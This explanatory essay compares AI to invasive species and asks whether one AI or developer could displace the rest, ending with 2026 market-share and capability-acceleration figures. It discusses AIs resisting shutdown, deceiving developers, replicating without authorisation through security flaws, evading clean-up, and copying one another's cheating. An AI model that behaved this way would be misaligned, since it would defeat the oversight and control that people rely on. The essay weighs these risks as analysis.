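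The change reached every part of the atmosphere and has lasted more than two billion years, far longer than any forest stand or invasion, but oxygen approached its modern level only 500 to 600 million years ago. For about 1.5 billion years after the Great Oxidation, aerobic bacteria branched into new lineages faster than anaerobic ones. Davín and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, lived between about 1.9 and 1.5 billion years ago. This ancestor already had mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that another cell took in and which use oxygen to release energy from food.

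## The argument that AI will spread like an invading species

The best-known comparison between AI and invasive species is about AI systems displacing people. This is different from one AI displacing all the others, and either could happen without the other. Many different AIs could displace people while still competing with one another, much as photosynthesis that splits water took over the sunlit parts of the planet without any single species of cyanobacterium taking over.

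### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, warned in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection could produce "AIs that act as an invasive species". He expects many AIs rather than one, because companies, armies and individuals want systems suited to their own tasks, and because a group of systems tends to be more accurate than any single member.

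His argument begins with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. These conditions do not require genes, or even reproduction in the ordinary sense. AIs differ in their goals and abilities, new AIs resemble old ones because developers adapt older models or reuse their designs and data, and people adopt some AIs far more widely than others.

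The next premise is that natural selection usually favours selfish traits. Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour selfish if it spreads the AI's own information at the expense of others, even if unintentionally. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. An AI that is awkward to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to replace. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds the example of AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs, which reduces human control.

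Selection must also be strong enough to overcome developers' efforts to make AI safe. Hendrycks argues that it will be stronger if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, and if companies and countries compete hard. Close cooperation between countries could weaken it.

Finally, AIs must outperform people at nearly everything and stop needing them. Hendrycks notes that computer chips operate at least a million times as fast as neurons. At that ratio, one second would give an AI as much thinking time as a person gets in 11 days. People would then become "a displaced, second-class species".

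Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, which limits what we can conclude from them. Hendrycks himself says that car designs and musical genres meet them too. He replies that cars are not agents and musical genres cannot exist without people, whereas AIs could act for themselves and eventually survive without people. If so, the danger comes from what selection favours and from the AIs' independence, and meeting the three conditions does not establish either.

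### Breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection in the wild. Dogs vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. Yet breeders have made many dogs docile by not breeding aggressive ones. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this definition AIs are domesticated, since developers decide which models to build, release and withdraw.

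A domesticated animal or AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could develop AIs to kill. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on what the breeders want, so selection alone is not enough to predict selfishness.

They also think AI development differs from typical natural selection in other ways. Engineers change many parts of a system at once and can partly predict the results. Developers borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent merge instead of branching. But borrowing could help a harmful trait spread, much as gene transfers between bacteria spread the ability to breathe oxygen.

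Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding and argued that competition limits developers' choices. If a company selects a safer but less capable AI, customers may move to a less careful rival, so the company ends up selecting whatever keeps it in business. On his view, the distinction between natural and artificial selection makes little difference.

Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that customers and regulators mostly want helpful, obedient systems, so competition can also favour docility. Thousands of people selecting for different things are also less likely to produce one selfish type, just as separate breeders produced many kinds of dog. But some of those people will want AIs for fraud or attacks. Boudry accepts this and attributes the harm to the people rather than to evolution, which helps explain the harm but does not prevent it.

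Much of this disagreement depends on how often people notice harmful traits. Suppose developers find and discard 90% of the designs that deceive their users. The remaining deceptive designs would have to be copied more than ten times as often as honest ones to spread. If developers find only 10%, being copied just over 11% more often is enough. So the same market could favour honest AIs or deceptive ones, depending on how well developers test for deception.

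### Breeding for intelligence

*Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, argues that AIs will become harder to control as they improve. It defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

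Farmers have selected animals for traits that don't affect whether people can control them, such as the taste of their milk. But AI developers select for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving or escaping its developers. Müller and colleagues therefore think that even the breeder scenario can go wrong.

Boudry's counterexample is chess. For decades, programmers have selected chess programs for strength, and the programs now play far better than any person but are no harder to control. However, a chess program can only choose moves, so the example is weak evidence about an AI that can write software, send messages and use other computers.

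Researchers also disagree about how close current methods are to the ecosystem scenario. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, can improve its own coding ability by taking a coding program from an archive, using a language model to write a new version, and testing the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards open-ended evolution, but Boudry classes it as breeding because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions are used to produce new ones.

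Boudry published a shorter version of his criticism in the same journal. The *Reply to Boudry* (2026), by Müller and colleagues, points out that developers can test only how a complex AI behaves, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. If an AI fails dangerously once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no such failure. A billion tasks in ordinary use would produce about 1,000 of them.

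Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked for millennia with only visible traits to guide them. That is true, but a fault in one dog is limited to that dog and perhaps its descendants, whereas every copy of an AI model has the same faults from the day of its release.

Boudry also doubts that language models deceive people in the evolutionary sense. He thinks they produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing, and that deceiving someone does nothing to help a model spread. When developers notice such behaviour, they train the next version to avoid it. Boudry and Friederich add that for deception to evolve, it would have to build up over many generations without developers successfully selecting against it. They accept, though, that an AI could deceive people catastrophically without having evolved to do so, which means their objection weakens the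 evolutionary explanation more than the case for worrying about AI deception.

### Escape from human control

Both sides agree that AIs reproducing without human control would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich compare this to animals going feral, while Rainey (2023) compares self-replicating AIs to viruses and other invasive organisms.

An imperfect attempt to eliminate escaped AIs would favour those best able to avoid it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose there are 10 million copies of an AI, each copy makes three more a day, and a daily clean-up deletes 99% of them. After five days, only about one would remain. But if a variant that started with ten copies multiplies at the same rate and the clean-up deletes only half of its copies, it would double daily, reaching 320 copies after five days and about 10,000 after ten.

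This example requires a variant that can evade deletion and pass that ability on. Perfect copies of one program would all be equally easy to delete, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses reproduce without such variation. However, AIs might not need random copying errors. They could inherit improvements that earlier versions had learned and redesign themselves deliberately, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the work by Müller and colleagues.

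AI systems can already reproduce in a limited sense. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AIs copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which AIs exploited security flaws in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They say these abilities did not evolve by natural selection but could allow it to begin.

By the invasion criterion, an AI can spread only if each copy leaves more than one surviving copy on average while the established defences are in place. An AI that has copied itself once may therefore still be unable to spread. Large models also need expensive chips, which limits where copies can run and makes them easier to notice. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable signs that a system is moving from the breeder scenario towards the ecosystem one. One such sign could be the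 average number of surviving copies that each copy leaves.

Boudry expects escaped AIs to resemble computer viruses, which have been in a long arms race with security software and have not caused a worldwide catastrophe. He thinks obedient AIs would help hunt the escaped ones. He adds that parasites almost never kill off their host populations, and that biological viruses often become less deadly over time.

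The record of biological invasions is less reassuring than that of parasites. A parasite that needs its host declines when the host becomes rare, but a rat that eats birds' eggs can switch to seeds, so losing the birds may not stop it.

For now AIs depend on people to make chips and run power stations, which makes them more like parasites than rats. This dependence gives people some protection, but it would weaken as machines took over the work. Hendrycks compares a stable relationship between people and AIs to the one between corals and the algae living inside them, in which the algae supply food and the coral supplies shelter and nutrients. But he doubts that people would have much to offer advanced AIs in return.

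The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues argue that when some experts consider the collapse of society possible, governments should prepare for the worst outcome. They want absolute, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Boudry objects that banning a technology also removes its benefits, and he points to the deaths from air pollution that followed opposition to nuclear power. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

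### Displacement without extinction

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, rejects the idea that evolution shows AI will wipe out humanity. In a passage quoted by Leonhard (2023), they conclude that AI acting on its own could not cause human extinction in any of the ways that past extinctions happened. They also think people misunderstand natural selection when they assume that a more intelligent species will eliminate a less intelligent one.

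Most of the extinctions that biologists link to invaders involved predators or diseases, and very few involved competition alone. This partly supports critics of the comparison, since AIs do not eat people or need the same food. Müller and colleagues reply that AIs and people share some other resources, so a population of AIs that kept copying itself would eventually divert what people need to survive. Data centres use electricity, land and often water. In terms of the Lotka–Volterra model, the question is whether growing AI use would reduce people's supply of these resources more than it limited the AIs themselves.

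Hendrycks's conclusion could hold without human extinction, because people could lose their jobs and their influence over important decisions while their numbers stayed the same. Native ants can likewise vanish from a valley while the species survives elsewhere. Richards and colleagues' conclusion is about extinction, so it does not rule out this milder kind of displacement.

### Could one AI displace all the others?

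The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known argument that AI could lead to a singleton in *Superintelligence* (2014). It begins with an AI that becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. Each improvement makes the next one easier, so its abilities increase rapidly. If this increase takes days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader could finish before the rival begins. It would then have what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it take over the world. Bostrom thought such an advantage likely if the increase took days, uncertain if it took months or years, and unlikely if it took decades.

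A draft essay, *The Polarity Problem*, gave its name to the question of whether power would end up with one AI or many. The answer depends partly on whether a small lead grows. Suppose two developers follow exactly the same path, three months apart. This invented example compares their AIs' abilities under three kinds of growth:

| How ability grows | Leader's ability relative to follower's, month 6 | Month 12 | Month 72 |
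|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes longer than the last | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.09 |
| Ability doubles every six months | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Each doubling takes less time, with runaway growth at month 13 | 1.4 | 4.0 | Runaway growth has already happened |

If growth slows, a follower three months behind nearly catches up with the leader. If ability doubles at a steady rate, the follower always has about 71% of the leader's ability. The lead becomes overwhelming only if growth accelerates, and physical limits would have to stop that acceleration at some point.

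A permanent lead could still be enough to eliminate a rival. In 2026 Langley proposed a model that combines self-improvement with competitive exclusion, and Chesson's condition for coexistence shows why the combination matters. If an AI's ability determined its competitive strength, two AIs with a niche overlap of 0.9 could coexist only if the lead were under 11%, so a steady lead of 41% would exclude the rival. With an overlap of 0.5, they would coexist despite the same lead. A singleton could therefore arise without runaway growth if AIs all competed for the same users, chips and power, but even a large lead might not be enough if they had different uses.

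Slowing growth would help a follower only if it survived the early years, when the gap was widest. In the example, its disadvantage falls within the 11% margin after about five years. An excluded developer could then return if someone was still willing to pay for it.

### Close races and coalitions

One argument for a multipolar outcome is that self-improvement takes time. If training a new model takes three to six months, a developer with a six-month lead can complete only one or two rounds before its rival starts. If each round brought a 30% gain, the developer would be 30% to 69% ahead. New data centres and power supplies also take months or years to build, however quickly an AI can think.

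Returns might diminish as well. In many experiments, each further reduction in a language model's prediction error has required a much larger increase in computing power. But those experiments used broadly similar methods. An AI that kept finding better methods could improve faster than this trend, and one that learned continuously or rewrote the software around its model could improve without a new training run. How long each round of improvement would take is therefore one of the most important unknowns in Bostrom's argument.

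The leader would also have to turn its ability into power before its rivals caught up. It might be able to sabotage their computers quickly, but buying up the world's chips or gaining political control would probably take longer than a lead of a few months. The rivals would have AIs nearly as good as the leader's to defend them, so the leader's success would depend heavily on whether computer systems are easier to attack than to protect. The leader would also have to be willing to use its advantage. The United States did not take over the world when it alone had nuclear weapons, but Bostrom thought that an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back than a human government.

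Hendrycks thinks weaker AIs can restrain a leader by joining forces, as long as no single AI is stronger than all the others combined. For example, four equal rivals could together outweigh a leader 41% stronger than each of them, but three could not outweigh a leader four times as strong as each. The weaker AIs would also have to trust one another enough to act together. A coalition able to restrain every AI might itself become a singleton if it acted as a single decision-maker.

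Dominance by copies of one AI could be fragile. Hendrycks notes that a competitor might find a weakness shared by all the copies, so a successful AI would have a reason to make varied successors instead. Disease may have exploited such a weakness in New Zealand's Argentine ants. An AI that could repair all its copies at once would be less vulnerable than the ants.

### Experiments with competing programs

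Researchers can observe evolution in simple programs that copy themselves, without waiting for animals to breed. *Evolving AI* (2026) quotes Müller and colleagues' view that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems.

In Tierra (1991), the classic example, the biologist Thomas Ray placed a self-copying program of 80 instructions in a simulated computer with room for 60,000. Random changes altered some copies, and when memory filled up, the system deleted mostly older programs. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the code for copying themselves. They ran their neighbours' copying code instead, and could reproduce faster because they were shorter. Other programs then evolved resistance to these parasites, and some exploited the parasites.

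Tierra supports the premise that selection can produce selfish behaviour that nobody designed, but not the idea that one selfish type will eliminate the rest, because the parasites could not reproduce without their hosts. It also provides little evidence about how soon AIs might evolve this way, since Ray supplied a program that could already copy itself and an environment that kept changing the copies.

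*Computational Life* (2024) describes a simulation that began with no self-copying programs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the researchers who rejected the extinction argument, and his colleagues filled it with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. They repeatedly picked two strings at random, joined them, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and split it back into two strings. They set no goal and rewarded no behaviour. In about 40% of runs, self-copying programs appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds.

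These programs spread by overwriting the strings they encountered. In Tierra, programs could use their neighbours' code but could not overwrite it, which may help explain why several types persisted there. Real computers are more like Tierra, because they usually restrict which programs can alter others. A self-copying AI would have to get around those restrictions, whereas the random strings had no defences against being overwritten. The programs in the soup were also far simpler than any language model.

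In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another and against simple fixed strategies. In each round, a player gains by betraying its partner, but two players who cooperate do better than two who betray each other. Strategies that scored well received more copies in the next phase. The researchers also varied how likely a match was to end after each round.

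The language models usually survived, and some increased their share. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and adapted when matches were likely to be short. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did badly in hostile conditions. The tournaments show that selection can favour one model's behaviour over another's, and that the winner can change with the environment. They do not show that models would reproduce or displace one another outside the game, because the researchers made all the copies and fixed the payoffs.

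Behaviour could also spread without any model gaining copies. Hendrycks notes that AIs could imitate the behaviour of earlier ones, including selfish behaviour. Suppose equal numbers of agents built on six different models work in teams, and one agent finds a way to cheat on a task. If its teammates see the cheat accepted, they might copy it and go on to cheat at other tasks.

Cheating would then pass between existing lineages, as oxygen-breathing did among bacteria. The effective number of models could stay at six while nearly all of them began to behave alike. The cheating agents would not need to outcompete the honest ones or make more copies of themselves, so having many separate AIs would not by itself protect people from a fault that AIs could learn from one another.

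## Competition among AI developers up to December 2026

In 2026 three companies took 69% of the money that businesses spent on using AI, up from 50% a year earlier, according to *2026* (2026), an annual report by the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The three were Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, as 岳 explained in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026).

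Whether one developer is taking over depends on the measure. The same is true of dominance in the *Gilbertiodendron* plots at Yangambi, where one tree species had most of the wood but only a quarter of the stems.

### Who holds what share

Concentration has grown most clearly in business spending on APIs, the connections through which other software uses a model. Anthropic's share rose from 40% in 2025 to 55% in 2026 and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. For 2026, the three squared shares sum to 0.3025 + 0.0961 + 0.0081 = 0.4067. The remaining 5% adds at most 0.0025, so the effective number of developers is about 2.45, down from between 3.4 and 3.6 in 2025.

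By total revenue, however, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI took in about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue rose from under 30% to 63%. But Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, and counting OpenAI's sales the same way would add roughly 40% to OpenAI's revenue, narrowing the gap to about $17 billion against $14 billion.

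Ordinary users have spread across more chatbots. Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, found that ChatGPT received about 87% of visits to the main chatbots in January 2025 and about 65% a year later, while Gemini's share rose from about 6% to 21%. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Similarweb report from July 2026 that found the market still fragmenting. In September, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the share of new Claude users who stayed for six months had risen from 25% to 45%.

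| Measure | Effective number, earlier | Effective number, later | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to chatbots | 1.3 (January 2025) | 2.1 (January 2026) | OpenAI both times |
| Business spending on APIs | 3.4–3.6 (2025) | 2.45 (2026) | Anthropic both times |
| Revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic only | 1.7 (third quarter 2025) | 1.9 (third quarter 2026) | OpenAI, then Anthropic |

A survey reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) asked 162 businesses which platform they mainly use to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's platform was named by 33%, Google's by 24% and Anthropic's by only 11%. This does not contradict the spending figures, because a business can run Anthropic's models on another company's platform.

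Many businesses pay more than one developer. Ramp, an American company that handles business spending, found that 44.8% of its customers paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). These shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of customers paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both companies. That is at least half of those that paid for AI. One developer can therefore gain a customer without the other losing one, although the two still compete for how much that customer spends.

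OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on much the same customers. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses, mostly technology, finance and technical services firms backed by venture capital, supplied 80% of the two companies' revenue. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. If those firms moved to a single supplier, market shares could shift quickly.

### Open-weight models

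Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that others can run the models themselves. Between September 2025 and September 2026, these open models' share of American business use rose from 11% to 19%, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. 岳 gives an average price of $0.13 per million tokens (pieces of words) for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would make up about 4% of spending, so price alone explains the difference between the two shares.

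Spending on open models is concentrated too. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, receives 61% of it, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu's GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%. The effective number is about 2.4. Kimi's share would just pass the 60% threshold for monodominance, but spending on Kimi is only about 2.4% of what American businesses spend on all models.

Downloads give a different picture from spending. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, estimated in November 2025 that Chinese developers had about 17% of the previous year's downloads and American developers about 16%. But a downloaded model may never be used, and the spending figures leave out companies' use of free models on their own computers.

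### Changes of leader and catch-up times

OpenAI led clearly in 2023. Menlo's previous report put OpenAI's share of business spending on models that year at 50% and Anthropic's at 12%. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had no equal for about a year. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched or beat GPT-4 on many tests.

OpenAI pulled ahead again with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. It previewed the first, o1, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that scored similarly to o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

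nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that this pseudonymous writer still adds to, traces the next change on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, and it led for a while. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either speed-up, so it was also faster afterwards, and it caught up and took the lead.

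The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by five to 22 months, depending on the test. In 2025 it put the average lag at about three months on its index. The best open-weight models were still some months behind in late 2026. These figures may understate the lag, because developers can train models for well-known tests and the leaders keep their strongest models private for a time. They still show that no released model has gone unmatched for much more than a year or two.

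### How an advance spreads

Published methods and data give every newcomer a better starting point. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, matching a 2019 result with the public recipe and data of 2025 takes about 1/44 of the computing power.

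The experiment stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of what leading models use, so the ratio may differ at full scale. It also covered only public work. If data matter most in large models too, a developer with better private data could keep an advantage even after its rivals learned its methods.

Developers can also train a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples and trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them. Those models became much better at reasoning without the expensive training that had produced R1. Distillation resembles the gene transfers that gave bacteria the ability to use oxygen, but it is much faster, taking only weeks.

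People carry knowledge between companies as well. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think China could probably also steal the recipe for an advanced American model, and perhaps the model itself (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### What keeps others out

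Most companies lack the money and computing power to compete at the top. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI has commitments of about $750 billion up to the end of the decade, as 박 reported in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would take 13 years to earn enough to cover its commitments, so both companies are relying on rapid growth. Commitments this large could entrench a leading company, or ruin it if its sales stalled.

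Anthropic gets some of its computing power from rivals, including Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). These suppliers can profit from Anthropic's growth, but they could also charge more or refuse to renew a contract.

Data from use could give popular systems a further advantage. On OpenRouter, a service that connects software to hundreds of models, agents now generate 80% of all tokens. Each task leaves a record of what worked, which a developer could use in training. But the large developers generally promise not to train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees, so usage share is a poor measure of how much training data they get from use.

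An unreleased model gives its owner an advantage that market shares do not show. Competitors cannot test it or train on its outputs, while its owner can use it for research. OpenAI's own figures include an internal model that predicts text better than any it has released.

### A faster fall in prediction error

OpenAI published those figures in November 2026. They show how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text before the training that turns them into assistants. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that publishing them would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

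The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn)

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, p1 is the probability the model gave the first token before seeing it, p2 is the same for the second token, and so on. A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI tested the models on its own code, which they had not seen in training.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

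The fall may mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and a model it finished around March 2026 combined the research from that whole period. Larger training runs then used computing power that was already available. On this account, much of the fall came from clearing a backlog, which OpenAI can do only once.

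At the new rate, the loss would fall by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. That exceeds two years of backlog at the old rate, but it does not refute gw, because the failed scaling was part of the reason the old rate was slow.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the measurement used a short test text and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. He still thinks the acceleration is probably real. He also points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though later training greatly improved the models.

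*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss although o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever succeeds, accounts for much of the difference. The Epoch index shows no break to match the recent fall in loss. METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that differences in how well models use long outputs could explain the mismatch (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

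The fall in loss is evidence that OpenAI has become much better at one stage of training. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI is increasing its lead over its rivals, since comparing them would require the rivals' losses on the same text.

### Better methods or more computing power

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, fewer than outsiders had usually estimated.

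If good methods matter more than enormous training runs, a company with less computing power could match the leader once it learned those methods. But finding them takes many experiments, and Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A developer with more of it can test more ideas, and it keeps its lead as long as it finds new methods faster than its old ones leak to rivals.

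Kaplan and Pachocki both want developers to slow down at agreed points. Pachocki proposes that each company stop at common limits, based partly on loss, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Followers could catch up while a leader waited at a limit. But as Lorica points out, the leader could use that time to improve its reinforcement learning and find better training methods, so a limit on loss alone might not close the gap.

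### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The strongest evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up comes from METR's 11-week study of the company, which drew on internal data and interviews with staff. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) describes the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined test score, up from about 15. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

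METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the speedup, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed their forecasts largely because of this estimate. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 was less than 4%. They now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

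Their simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure, and a later date when they also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. They wrote the update quickly and could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong.

These forecasts are about when such AI will arrive, not whether only one company will have it. A developer working at 1.7 times the old pace makes about eight months more progress each year, measured at the old pace, than a rival that has not sped up. If the rival speeds up equally, it falls no further behind.

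nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration at all. OpenAI's progress doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have been responsible, and Anthropic's doubled in much the same way a year later. Both companies may simply have sped up when they began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, with Anthropic starting later. What METR measured would then be an advance spreading from one developer to another.

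Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which predates METR's study, fits this idea. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of them, two separate straight lines predicted later results best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

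Anthropic's progress should keep getting faster if AI is doing more and more of its research, but should settle at its new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024, if a late start on reasoning explains the change. The estimates of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November suggest that progress is still accelerating, but both depend on judging how much of it to credit to AI.

### A technical gain that did not sell

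GPT-6.2, OpenAI's best released model at predicting text, did not attract the customers the company wanted. Landymore reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also linked the slowdown to the model's reception. OpenAI said its advertising business was growing quickly.

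Anthropic's growth has also slowed. Its revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. The average price of a million tokens on Ramp fell by 21% in one month. Anthropic would have little reason to cut prices so fast if it had escaped competition.

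New rivals can still grow, at least from a small share. In September, 4.1% of Ramp's customers paid SpaceXAI, and in October 6.3% did. SpaceXAI meets the invasion criterion on that measure for now, helped by a large supply of computing power that few newcomers have.

### Several companies, but how many types?

Models from different companies often give similar answers. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers described time as a river or a weaver. Models from different companies sometimes produced identical phrases.

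AI models also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four choices, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but the more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make similar mistakes, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

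Ecologists have a way to allow for such similarity. In 2012 Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a version of the effective number that also counts pairs of different types, each weighted by how alike they are from 0 to 1. If every pair of developers has the same similarity z, and S is the sum of squared shares, the formula becomes:

effective number = 1 / (S + z × (1 − S))

For business spending on APIs in 2026, S is about 0.41. After removing the matches expected by chance, the 60% agreement becomes a similarity of (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.4, which lowers the effective number of developers from 2.45 to about 1.5. This is only a rough illustration, because the error study used older models and its test questions cover a small part of what models do. But a business that uses a second company's model to check the first gets less protection than would be expected from the number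 of companies.

The developers also share suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines needed to print the chips' finest patterns. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the fast memory used with these chips. An earthquake or blockade that stopped TSMC's factories would cut off new chips for nearly every leading developer, though it would do less harm to developers that already had many chips installed.

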